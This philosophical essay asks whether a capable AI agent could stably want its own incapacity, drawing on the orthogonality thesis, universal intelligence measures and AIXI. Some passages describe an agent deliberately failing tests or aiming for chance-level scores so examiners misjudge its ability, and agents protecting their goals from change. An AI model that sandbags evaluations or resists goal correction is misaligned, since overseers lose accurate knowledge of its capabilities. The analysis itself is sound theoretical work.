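# Can a highly capable agent stably value its own low capability?

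## The question and the terms it needs

An agent can have goals about itself. People want to be fitter, kinder or less anxious, and it seems a person could also want to be less intelligent. In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, this last wish is an awkward exception to the view that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) mentioned it in part of one sentence in *The Superintelligent Will*. Later writers have mostly set such goals aside or cited them as a counterexample, usually in a few lines.

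One example is an artificial agent that can read and rewrite its own code, predicts and plans well, and finds good means to whatever end it has. Its only end is to be incapable in every period of its existence, where a period might be a day or a second. An agent that wanted to cure a disease would keep finding its intelligence useful, but this agent's intelligence is useful to it mainly for getting rid of that intelligence. The better it is at achieving its end, the sooner it should become incapable. The standard answer is that the agent would use its ability once, to degrade itself, and from then on only an incapable agent could have the goal. That may be right, but it depends on terms that people use loosely.

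### Agents, capability and goals

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Deciding which systems qualify is hard, and Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, settles for an informal test: a system has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A commuter passes because she reaches her desk whether she takes the train, catches the bus during a train strike or walks in the snow. The test is loose, since a marble that rolls from any point on the side of a bowl also ends up at the bottom. Unlike the marble, the commuter has some picture of where different actions would lead. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, instead takes goals to be, roughly, the things that motivate a system's behaviour or the states it wants to achieve.

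Capability, or intelligence, is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning across many tasks, whatever goals that skill serves. Someone who can organise a large wedding could use the same skill to plan a strike or a burglary. A program that plays superb chess and does nothing else has little capability in this sense. Armstrong would prefer the word "efficiency", because he cares about whether the agent can achieve its goals in general situations, however it works inside.

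Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, define final goals as those an agent values in their own right and instrumental goals as means to them. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with ability across all kinds of tasks.) For example, if a woman catches a bus to hear a concert that she wants to hear for its own sake, catching the bus is an instrumental goal and hearing the concert is a final one. She would give up the bus if someone offered her a lift, but she would feel cheated if she were offered a refund in place of the concert. An agent has a low-capability goal if one of its final goals is to have little capability itself.

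A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. A diner might give 10 to a Thai meal, 6 to a pizza and 0 to going hungry. Suppose the diner has no booking, so the Thai restaurant has a 50% chance of turning them away, and nothing else will be open by then. Going there has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than the certain 6 of the pizza, so a diner who maximises expected utility orders the pizza. The numbers don't measure whether the diner's tastes are good ones to have.

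A simple utility function for the self-rewriting agent could, for example, award one point for each period in which the agent's capability is below some low mark, and nothing for any other period. Over ten periods, a history in which the agent stays well above the mark scores 0, and one in which it is below the mark from the fourth period on scores 7. The points are added up just as they would be if the function counted meals or money. Armstrong distinguishes a utility function that engineers write into a program from one that merely describes preferences an agent has by some other route. The agent in this example has the written kind, so it could edit the code for its goal, just as it could edit its planning routines.

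### The orthogonality thesis and its exception

Bostrom named the general rule the orthogonality thesis and gave it its usual wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If intelligence runs along the bottom and final goals up the side, nearly every point stands for a possible agent, including a very intelligent one that wants to count grains of sand and a dull one that wants to end poverty. Bostrom qualifies both halves of the claim with "more or less", and he argues only that these combinations are logically possible, since engineers might find a given one very hard to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, likewise takes it to mean that at least one possible design exists for a given combination, though many particular designs may be unable to take on a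 particular goal.

The thesis depends on a narrow definition of intelligence as instrumental reasoning alone. Bostrom wants to predict what artificial systems would do, and for that purpose their ability to achieve their ends matters more than whether a philosopher would approve of those ends. He also wants to avoid a dispute about rationality. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except when they fall on a Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational. The man may plan flawlessly around his indifference, booking every dentist's appointment for a Tuesday. Under Bostrom's definition, he would then count as highly intelligent whether or not he is fully rational. Similarly, a wish to be stupid may be foolish, but that alone does not show that the agent reasons badly about how to fulfill it.

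Not everyone accepts the thin definition. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the standard argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" ambiguously, to mean both instrumental intelligence and a more general kind that would include the ability to reconsider one's own goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument survives. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a broader objection, that intelligence and values are not independent at all, because evolved creatures learn what they need to learn in order to survive and flourish. That is a good reason to expect few evolved creatures to want to be stupid, but a much weaker reason, if it is one, to think that no possible agent could.

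Dung's answer to the point about reconsidering goals applies directly here. A superintelligence, meaning a mind vastly superior to any human one, might be able to reconsider its final goal but have no motive to change it, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has. Similarly, the self-rewriting agent could grant that most observers find its wish absurd, but it would usually keep the wish because dropping it would not bring more periods of incapacity.

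Bostrom qualified the thesis in 2012. Very simple systems may lack the memory for complex motivations, and a system may need some processing power before motivations can guide its decisions at all. He adds that minds that can modify themselves may face "dynamical constraints", but says only that an intelligent mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long. *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book, lists a similar qualification from the book. The 2012 example doesn't cover an agent whose desire is mild or patient, or one that can't modify itself.

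Bostrom calls these constraints weak. Lincoln Cannon disagrees in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012). He extends the example to any purpose that directly or indirectly undermines the agent that has it, and concludes that the constraint is serious because there are innumerable such purposes. Miller and colleagues describe the superintelligence that wants to be stupid as Bostrom's own counterexample to his thesis. Armstrong excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence from the version of the thesis he defends.

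A second thesis of Bostrom's, instrumental convergence, makes the goal look even stranger. It holds that some means are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The usual examples are survival, resources and greater intelligence, and Miller and colleagues compare this to safely guessing that a stranger values health and wealth. The low-capability goal seems to conflict with this thesis, because the agent wants to be without greater intelligence. They don't contradict each other outright, since Bostrom writes of a wide range of goals, not all goals, and allows exceptions to the usefulness of cognitive enhancement (an agent's raising of its own capability). Miller and colleagues also name a final goal that partly involves being irrational as an exception to the general drive towards rationality. Some tension remains because the agent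 may need skill to bring about its own incapacity, as with any other outcome.

### Existing together and going on together

Part of the disagreement over whether the constraint is weak comes from confusing two questions. One is whether an agent can be highly capable and have a low-capability goal at the same moment, and the other is whether it can remain that way. The first might be possible even if the second is not. For example, someone can lie awake at midnight wanting to be asleep without any contradiction. If she falls asleep, the combination ends, but that doesn't mean it was impossible.

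Armstrong takes the orthogonality thesis to be about "possible states". He declines to argue that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time, which he thinks could be hard even to define. On his reading, a superintelligence that wants to be stupid is not a counterexample, even if it soon becomes stupid, because it combines high intelligence with that goal until then. Cannon's innumerable self-undermining purposes don't refute the thesis on this reading either, because he concludes that agents with such purposes cannot perpetuate themselves as they are, which is a claim about duration. If the thesis were about lasting combinations, Cannon would have a real objection and Miller and colleagues would have a real counterexample.

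The agent's environment matters as well as the time. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis from a weak one. Under the strong thesis, nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment. Under the weak thesis, nearly every pairing is possible in at least one environment. An agent with no tools for changing itself might remain highly capable and dissatisfied with its capability indefinitely, which would be enough to satisfy the weak thesis for this pairing. An agent with full access to its own code is the harder case.

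A pairing of capability and goal is stable if the agent, acting on that goal, would not end the pairing itself. Outside events, such as someone switching the agent off, do not make the pairing unstable. Most discussion of stability concerns only the goal. Yudkowsky asks what Gandhi would do if someone offered him a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he expects that the new desire would lead him to kill, which he now opposes. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible would refuse a similar change to its goal, and it would normally protect its intelligence too, since keeping each leads to more paperclips. An agent that wants to be incapable seems to have the usual reason to protect its goal, but it has reason to protect its intelligence only as far as the goal still requires it.

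### Incapacity as an end and as a means

People sometimes have good reasons to make themselves less able, and most of those reasons have nothing to do with a low-capability goal. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), argues that greater intelligence or skill in debate is not always an advantage in a negotiation and can be a handicap. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the buyer gets the house for $4,000 less than it is worth to him because he gave up his ability to concede.

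*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) extended the point to reason itself: "It may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". A man who fears extortion might drug his own brain, or break the hand he signs cheques with. The blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) quotes a similar case from Parfit. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man hands over the gold in his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him entirely irrational and begs the robber to go ahead, so the robber has no threat that could make him open the safe.

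In these cases incapacity is an instrumental goal, and it helps only because an opponent can see it. The buyer's bet is a needless risk if the seller never hears of it. The benefit also tends to be temporary. Schelling describes a power to suspend certain rational abilities in particular situations, and Parfit's father presumably hopes that the drug will wear off once the robber has gone. An agent with a low-capability goal values its incapacity whether or not anyone sees it, and on the utility function above it never wants its abilities back.

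An agent can have instrumental reasons for incapacity even without an opponent. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself there permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. A software agent might likewise shed abilities to save storage or processing. We can tell such an agent from one with a low-capability goal by removing every further benefit of incapacity and seeing whether the agent still wants it. A buyer who can get the house for $16,000 anyway has no reason to make the bet. The self-rewriting agent, however, would want to be incapable just as much in a world with no rivals, free computing power and nobody watching.

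## What it could mean to want low capability

Even an agent that wants incapacity for its own sake could want several different things. Suppose a strong chess player says she wishes she were bad at chess. She might want to lose her games, to stop playing, or to lose the skill itself. She might only want to be worse than her brother, or to forget how one famous game ended. Or she might dislike good chess and want the world to have no strong players, herself included. An agent could have the same six wishes about capability in general, and an agent that can rewrite its own code would act very differently depending on which it had.

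### Six readings of the goal

Each wish gives a different rule for awarding points to the self-rewriting agent.

| Reading | The agent gets one point for each period in which |
|---|---|
| Score | it gets zero on a test of general ability |
| Non-use | it makes no use of the abilities it has |
| Inability | its capability is below a low mark |
| Relative | at least one other agent is more capable than it is |
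| Narrow | it does not know one particular fact |
| Impersonal | no agent anywhere, itself included, has capability above the mark |

The standard answer, that the agent would degrade itself and stay degraded, best fits the inability reading, on which the agent wants to lack abilities rather than just leave them unused. A surgeon who retires while she can still operate has stopped using her ability but has not lost it, unlike one who has forgotten how to operate. The self-rewriting agent could leave its abilities unused from the first period by doing nothing, although it might need some judgement to keep doing nothing while people or other programs made demands on it. Under a strict version of the non-use rule, even the planning that kept it idle would count as using an ability, and the agent would lose the point.

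The chess player can become worse than her brother by neglecting her own game, but she can also hire him a good coach. An agent with the relative goal could likewise build a more capable agent and keep all its own abilities, so it might stay highly capable indefinitely. The narrow goal is just as undemanding. A reader halfway through a detective novel doesn't want to know who the murderer is, and her cleverness may even help her avoid finding out. Bostrom allows that an agent could be extremely intelligent without being fully rational in every domain, so a few gaps in its knowledge or reasoning need not make it incapable. The impersonal goal is much more demanding, because it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other machines and with itself.

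### Scoring zero on a test

Wanting to be incapable is different from wanting bad results, though the two are easy to confuse because people usually judge ability from results. Suppose an agent must answer all 100 questions on a multiple-choice test, each with four options and one correct answer. If it guesses throughout, it will score about 25. Its chance of scoring zero is $0.75^{100}$, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

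Anyone who reliably scores zero must therefore know a lot. For a nine in ten chance of a zero, a test-taker needs a 99.9% chance of missing each of the 100 questions, since $0.999^{100}$ is roughly 0.9. Scoring zero still takes less knowledge than getting a perfect score. A student who can rule out exactly one wrong option per question could score zero by always choosing that option, but if she tried to do well, she would have to guess among the other three and would score about 33.

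On a true-false test the difference disappears, because anyone who knows which answer is wrong also knows which is right. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, use this case to suggest that we might consider someone who gets every question wrong intelligent, assuming they meant to. They quote Socrates's similar point that a wise person can lie every time, whereas an ignorant person who wants to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident.

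Suppose the self-rewriting agent wants to score zero in every period, and each test has new questions from many subjects. A stored answer key wouldn't help, so the agent needs broad, up-to-date knowledge to avoid the right answers. If it degraded itself into a guesser, it would score about 25 on each test and almost certainly never score zero again. It therefore has the same reason to protect its capability as an agent that wants to cure a disease.

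Whether a low score requires high capability depends on what counts as low. If the agent only wants to score below 30, a guesser will manage it about 85% of the time, and if blank answers count as wrong, an agent that answers nothing will score zero. High capability is necessary only when the target is well below what chance would give. An able agent could also aim for 25, the score a guesser would get on average, and an examiner then couldn't tell from the score alone how much the agent knew.

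### The paradox of succeeding at incapacity

The inability reading has its own difficulty, because it quickly leads to a paradox if we define capability as success at one's own goals. This definition shortens a rough one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, on which an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Müller and Cannon (2021) quote Russell's definition in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They also assume that Bostrom put "more or less" into the orthogonality thesis to allow for paradoxes, and give the example of a goal that implies reducing intelligence.

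Suppose the agent's only desire is to be incapable. If it is incapable, it has everything it wants, so it is successful and therefore capable. If it is capable, it lacks the only thing it wants, so it is unsuccessful and therefore incapable. Neither description is consistent. If this reasoning were sound, the agent could not succeed at being incapable, and we would not need to ask whether it would degrade itself.

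### Measuring capability over many tasks

The paradox arises because a single success is enough to make the agent count as capable. Suppose instead that we list 1,000 varied tasks, such as booking a journey, repairing a pump and predicting next month's rainfall, and call an agent incapable if it can do fewer than 100 of them. An agent that has degraded itself might manage only a dozen, so it would still be incapable even though it has the one thing it wants.

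However, "be incapable" should not be on the list. If it were, the contradiction would return for an agent that could manage exactly 99 of the other tasks. Counting its incapacity as a success would raise its total to 100, so it would no longer be incapable, and its total would fall back to 99.

The best-known formal measure of this general kind comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

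$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent is π (pi), a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment is μ (mu), a rule that produces the agent's observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simple environments count for more than complex ones. The agent's intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of these weighted rewards across E.

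In a made-up example with only three environments, of complexity 3, 5 and 10 bits, the weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that expects rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in them has a Υ of 0.1125 + 0.0156 + 0.0002, or about 0.128, most of it from the simplest environment. The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can calculate K exactly, so an agent that wanted a low Υ would have to rely on an approximation.

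The formula gives sensible results for many agents. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose Υ is very low because it does very well in one fairly complex environment but badly almost everywhere else. However, Υ depends on the choice of reference machine. Alexander and Hutter point out that one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments are the easiest to program. Anyone who wrote a low-capability goal in terms of Υ would need to choose the machine first, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls that choice "highly nontrivial".

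A more serious problem here is that the rewards come from the environment and don't depend on the agent's own goals. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. A player might be able to work this out easily but not care about money, and say "two" every round out of habit. She will win as often as someone who says "two" because he can't work out the odds. Similarly, an able agent that ignored rewards in every environment would have a low Υ, even though it had lost none of its skill.

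Legg and Hutter recognise that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense but have no desire to use its intelligence. They set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is reasonable for people who want to build useful machines, but here it matters whether an agent lacks a capability or just doesn't use it. An agent that ignores rewards today might pursue them tomorrow if its goal changed, unless it had deleted its planning routines.

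In the original version, an agent that ignores rewards would still score above zero, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. Alexander and Hutter allow punishments as well as rewards, so such an agent can score exactly zero. They pair each environment with a mirror image, with rewards and punishments swapped. An agent that ignores both behaves the same way in each environment, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. These gains and losses cancel out if the reference machine gives both environments equal weight, which only certain machines do.

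An agent that sought punishment could have a negative score. Alexander and Hutter suggest that we might take the absolute value, which would turn −0.4 into 0.4 and so count skill at collecting punishments as intelligence. They treat this as an equally valid measure of something different, the ability to push rewards to an extreme in either direction. The student who deliberately gets everything wrong would get credit under this measure, but the player who says "two" out of habit would still score zero.

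Measuring capability over many tasks therefore removes the contradiction, but if the measure only records results, the agent can satisfy its goal by not trying.

### Putting dates on capability

Another way to resolve the paradox is to specify when the agent is capable. The self-rewriting agent can be capable on Monday, use its skill to remove its planning routines, and be incapable on Tuesday. This is no more paradoxical than a woman driving her only car to the scrapyard and leaving it there.

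Dates explain how an agent can use its ability to get rid of that ability, but they don't quite settle whether the agent is capable on Tuesday. It then has what it wants, so if that is enough to make it capable, the paradox returns. Russell's fuller wording helps because it concerns what the agent's actions are likely to achieve. The agent's actions on Tuesday may contribute nothing to its success, which came from what it did on Monday.

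Legg and Hutter give an example that similarly separates success from intelligence. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, so a sensible player soon says "Yes" every time. In the thirteenth round, without warning, the questioner will shoot a player who says "Yes". A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and live. The sensible player still made the more intelligent choice, given what she knew, and the survivor was lucky. A degraded agent isn't lucky in quite the same way, since its earlier self planned the result, but on Tuesday it shows no more skill than the survivor did.

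### Ability and performance

The remaining option is to separate what an agent can do from what it does, which is an old distinction. In Plato's *Hippias (minor)*, Socrates asks whether the better runner is the one who runs slowly on purpose or the one who can't help it, and Hippias chooses the first. In Perseids' *Hippias Minor*, an online text of the dialogue, Socrates says that a man has power if he does what he wishes when he wishes, leaving aside cases such as illness. Hippias is good at arithmetic, so he could give the product of three and seven hundred faster than anyone if he wanted to, and he keeps that power even if he answers wrongly or stays quiet.

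Plato used cases like deliberate limping to argue that a person who is willingly bad is better than one who is unwillingly bad. Aristotle objected in *Metaphysics* that a man who limps on purpose may be better off than one who can't avoid it, but only because "limping" here means mimicking a limp. If the man made himself lame on purpose, he would presumably be worse off. Similarly, an agent that deliberately fails a test is only mimicking low capability, while one that deletes its planning routines loses the skill even if it does so willingly.

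We can make the distinction more exact for a software agent by imagining a copy that is identical except that its goal is to do well at whatever tasks it is given. The original has the ability if the copy does well, and lacks it if the copy still fails at nearly everything. When the copy's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, its Υ is a reasonable measure of the original's ability, because the copy has no reason to ignore rewards.

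This also resolves the paradox. A degraded agent that wanted low capability has what it wants, even though a copy of it with ordinary goals would be very bad at pursuing them. These facts are compatible because the first concerns whether the agent's desire is satisfied and the second concerns its skill. The agent was highly capable at an earlier time and became degraded later.

The comparison works best for an agent whose goal is a separate piece of code, as in the running example. In a person, or a machine whose goals and skills depend on the same parts, it might be impossible to change one without changing the other. We would then have to estimate ability less directly, perhaps by offering the agent something else it wants. This wouldn't work on an agent that wants only to be incapable, because there would be nothing else to offer it.

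### Which abilities count

It also matters which abilities the agent wants to lack. Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference between instrumental and general intelligence with a foot soldier and a general. The foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. If capability meant general intelligence, an agent that could no longer question its own goal would be less capable, even if it still planned very well.

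In his reply, Häggström doubts that any aspect of general intelligence is non-instrumental, and says he would find it hard to name one that does not serve some goal. He imagines a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips and which is captured by a more powerful machine. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, and promises to make a mountain-sized heap of them if it agrees. The machine considers its own goal and gives it up, but it does all this reasoning to get more paperclips.

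Capability can keep its earlier meaning whether Häggström or Müller and Cannon are right. If Häggström is right, a broad measure of instrumental skill already includes the ability to think about goals. If Müller and Cannon are right, the measure leaves that ability out. But they accept the orthogonality thesis only for instrumental intelligence, so an exception to the thesis would still have to concern instrumental intelligence.

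Häggström also notes that intelligence has many dimensions, and that an increase means doing better on at least one without doing worse on any other. By the same standard, an agent that became worse at planning but better at prediction would not clearly be less capable overall. We can avoid weighing skills against each other by counting an agent as incapable only if it is poor at all of them.

### Lacking the ability in every period

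From here on, an agent with a low-capability goal is one that wants to be incapable in every period. It gets a point for a period only if it would do badly across a wide range of tasks even if it had a goal that gave it every reason to do well. The goal covers every period because an agent that wanted to be incapable only on a certain date, such as the last day of next year, could stay as capable as it liked until then.

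Lacking the ability must also include being unable to regain it quickly. Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child knows less but may learn faster, and they give more weight to learning and adapting as quickly as the problem allows. Suppose the self-rewriting agent erased everything it knew about medicine, engineering and languages but kept its ability to learn, and could relearn all of it in an afternoon. It would be ignorant for a few hours, and if we assessed it over one-second periods, it might even look incapable for thousands of periods. But it would still have most of what we mean by intelligence, so it would not yet have the low capability it wants.

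On this reading, an agent that wants low capability wants to lack the ability, so it would not achieve its goal at all by failing every test and ignoring every reward while its intelligence remained intact. This rules out an easy argument that a capable agent could keep the goal forever by behaving that way. Such behavior might satisfy an agent that wanted to score zero or leave its abilities idle. Accepting the argument means mistaking poor performance for inability, and an observer could make the same mistake. A researcher who watched the agent score zero month after month might conclude that it had got rid of its intelligence, when it was using that intelligence to choose the wrong answers.

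## Whether a capable agent can have this goal at all

The standard answer assumes that a highly capable agent could want to lack its abilities. Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis at length but leaves such agents out. He begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. The draft he posted in 2012 lists "I want to be an idiot!" among the goals that cause trouble, and the published 2013 version replaces it with "I want to be much less efficient!" Both versions also mention an indirect case, an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be stupid.

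He therefore defends a restricted thesis, that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not "refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence". The first condition rules out, for example, a goal whose description would take five planets' worth of material. The second rules out much more than the wish to be stupid. It also excludes the goal of being as intelligent as possible, though there is no obvious reason why an agent with that goal would have trouble being intelligent. The indirect case may not be a problem either. If the people the agent wants to impress can't tell an idiot from a good actor, it can pretend to be an idiot and keep its intelligence.

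Armstrong can exclude so much because he is arguing against the belief that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and behave well, and agents that want to be stupid have little bearing on that belief. He doesn't claim that such agents are impossible, and he even says that one could make a case that an agent with this goal might start at any level of intelligence. He sets the goal aside because the agent would not stay intelligent for long, and because it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place.

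Neither reason rules out a capable agent with this goal. The first is about what happens after the agent has both the intelligence and the goal. Even if the pairing wouldn't last, it could still exist, as it does for the woman who lies awake wanting to be asleep. The second is about what happened earlier, but we can be unable to explain how an agent came to have both without that making the pairing impossible. To find out whether it is possible, we need to look at the time in between, when the agent would be capable and would want not to be.

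### The proof from AIXI

The most direct way to show that an agent could have a goal is to describe one that does. Armstrong's example is AIXI, an idealised planner devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, discards those that conflict with what it has observed, and gives simpler ones more weight, as in the formula for Υ. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, observes what happens and repeats the calculation. No real computer could run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many environments and uses their exact complexity.

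AIXI follows the same procedure whatever earns the reward, so it seems that we could give it any goal. It would be a superb paperclip maker if rewarded for each paperclip, or a superb doctor if rewarded for each life saved. Armstrong wrote in his draft that the orthogonality thesis "seems trivially true" in this extreme case. He had already excluded goals about the agent's own intelligence, so he didn't apply the AIXI proof to them, though it may seem to cover them too.

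Suppose we give AIXI one point for each period in which its capability is below the low mark. Its capability depends on the rule it uses to choose actions, and that rule never changes. AIXI's rule has the highest possible Υ whatever happens in its environment, so it will score 0 in every period no matter what it does. Since every action has the same score, it has no reason to prefer one to another, and it will behave just like an agent that wants nothing. Bostrom suggests that an agent may not really have a set of motivations unless they are integrated with the way it makes decisions, and a goal that can never affect a decision hardly meets that condition.

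We might try to solve the problem by letting AIXI, running on an impossibly large computer, control a robot arm next to that computer's power cable. AIXI could predict that its camera would go dark if the arm pulled out the cable. It could even allow for a future in which its actions no longer had any effect. But it calculates the value of each action by assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step, so it never considers a plan such as "choose badly from Thursday onwards".

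An examiner could instead test AIXI in every period and reward it whenever it failed. Such rewards suit AIXI's design, and Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, a version that a computer could in principle run, can only care about its sensory data, such as a reward signal. But AIXI would learn to fail the tests, which would give it the score goal without reducing its ability to plan.

Armstrong's published version adds another idealised agent. A supercomputer outside the universe, with unlimited power and a decent understanding of physics, predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside. If the supercomputer's goal were for the obedient agent to be incapable, it could tell the agent to smash its own circuits. But the agent had little capability of its own, and smashing its circuits would leave the supercomputer, which did all the planning, intact.

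Yudkowsky recognises a similar limit. The simplest formulas for agents with unlimited computing power describe agents that are larger than their environments and cannot modify themselves, though they may create other agents. He says that if we had only those formulas, an agent's ability to reflect on itself could still, in theory, somehow defeat the orthogonality thesis. The formulas at least show that a paperclip maker's goal can guide a very capable planner, because that goal is about something outside the agent. The low-capability goal is about the agent's own capability, which the formulas hold fixed.

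Armstrong's argument for getting from ideal planners to agents that could exist in our world doesn't work for the goal of being incapable. He imagines asking an AIXI-like super-agent to design a real-world AI that would accomplish the super-agent's own goals. A super-agent that wanted paperclips would design a highly capable paperclip maker, so such a machine must be possible. But if the super-agent wanted its product to be incapable, it could design something inert, such as a brick. If it wanted to be incapable itself, it would design a machine to attack the super-agent, and that machine wouldn't need to want its own incapacity.

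The designer therefore has to want both the capability and the goal, and Armstrong describes a suitable incentive in a footnote. A truthful and powerful being tells a society to design an algorithm with a certain goal. It promises great goods if they succeed and destruction if they fail, and adds that nobody will ever use the algorithm. A brick would not meet this demand, so the designers would have to work out how a planner could have a goal about itself.

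### A planner inside its own world

The designers could start with an ordinary program that arranges business trips. It has a model of the world, a utility function and a search routine that predicts the results of plans and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Its model includes airports and hotels, but also the office computer it runs on and the files that contain its planning routines. Suppose the program is highly capable, and the designers replace its utility function with one that gives a point for each period in which the program is incapable.

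The program now has to predict its own capability under different plans, which it can do without foreseeing every thought it will have. For example, it can predict that without its planning files it would fail at nearly all of 1,000 varied tasks. In a made-up case with ten periods, it might expect 0 points from booking another flight, 0 from ordering more memory and 9 from deleting the files at the end of the first period. These scores differ, unlike AIXI's, so the goal can guide its choice. The program is highly capable while it compares these plans, even though its only final goal is to be incapable.

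The Gödel machine, which is on Armstrong's list of computable relatives of AIXI, is close to this design. The machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, can rewrite any part of its own code, including its planning routines, once it has proved that the change would raise its expected utility.

All this assumes that highly capable planning programs are possible. Armstrong makes the same assumption, because without it the orthogonality thesis has no useful content. If such programs are possible, the only special machinery the low-capability goal seems to need is a way for the program to predict its own ability.

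An agent that plans for only a few seconds may not count as having a goal. Armstrong's test is whether the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and a program that runs once has only one. We could still apply the test by running 100 copies in different situations. Some would have their files on a distant server, some would need a password, and some could only ask a technician for help. If nearly all of them ended up incapable, and in different ways, it would be hard to deny that they had wanted to be. Any that persuaded a technician to help would also have shown some skill.

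Another worry is that the goal itself may be flawed, as some goals about one's own intelligence are. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for a more intelligent version of itself. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some true statement that it can't prove. If the more intelligent version reasons like such a system, becoming that version won't help the agent, because the Gödel statement is one that version can't prove. The goal of being incapable tomorrow doesn't have this difficulty, because being incapable is clearly possible.

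An agent can have a goal that is impossible to achieve, and people have spent years trying to do impossible things. Yudkowsky gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Nobody could work out how to do this, however much they were paid. Armstrong thinks an intelligence could have the goal of disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "A" and "if A, then B". It would realise it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

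The exact wording of the goal does matter in one respect, because the agent is capable while it makes its plan and has already lost the point for the first period. If each incapable period earns one point, it can still get the other nine. But if it got a single point only for being incapable in every period, all its plans would score 0, and it would be as indifferent as AIXI.

Yudkowsky also says that the thesis is not literally universal, but his exception is different. It covers goals that specify how the agent must think as well as what must happen. For example, a goal might require the agent to make paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. The low-capability goal is also about the agent's mind, but it specifies only the condition the mind should be in, so the agent can use any reasoning that achieves that condition.

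He also suggests imagining that aliens will pay us to achieve a goal. If we could work out how to earn the money, an agent that wanted the same result for its own sake could do at least as well. Suppose the aliens offered a woman's family a million dollars for every day she was incapable. She might refuse, but she would have no special difficulty thinking of ways to make herself incapable, and an agent with the low-capability goal could think of the same ways.

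### How such an agent could arise

Armstrong's question about origins is still fair for an agent that had the goal before it became intelligent, because an agent that wants to be stupid has no obvious reason to study. But the travel program was capable before it had the goal, and engineers could also build an agent with both the capability and the goal from the start.

An agent built whole is intelligent when it is first switched on, so it never has to become intelligent. Armstrong says that if a program has a separate utility function, we could simply replace that function with any other, but he admits that many designs, such as neural networks, have no such part. Bostrom expects simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, to be easier to give a machine than human values. A goal of incapacity is harder to specify than it sounds, because the programmers would have to write code that recognises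 incapacity. If they used test scores, the agent would fail tests on purpose. It would be better for the program to estimate how many tasks a copy of itself with ordinary goals could do, but that is much harder to code.

Engineers could also change the goal of an agent that is already capable. Armstrong imagines a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in poor countries, and surgery that changes "saving lives" to "maximising paperclips" but leaves the rest of the worker's mind intact. He calls this speculative. We could also imagine changing "saving lives" to "being incapable". The charity worker became good at planning in order to save lives, and would keep that skill after the operation.

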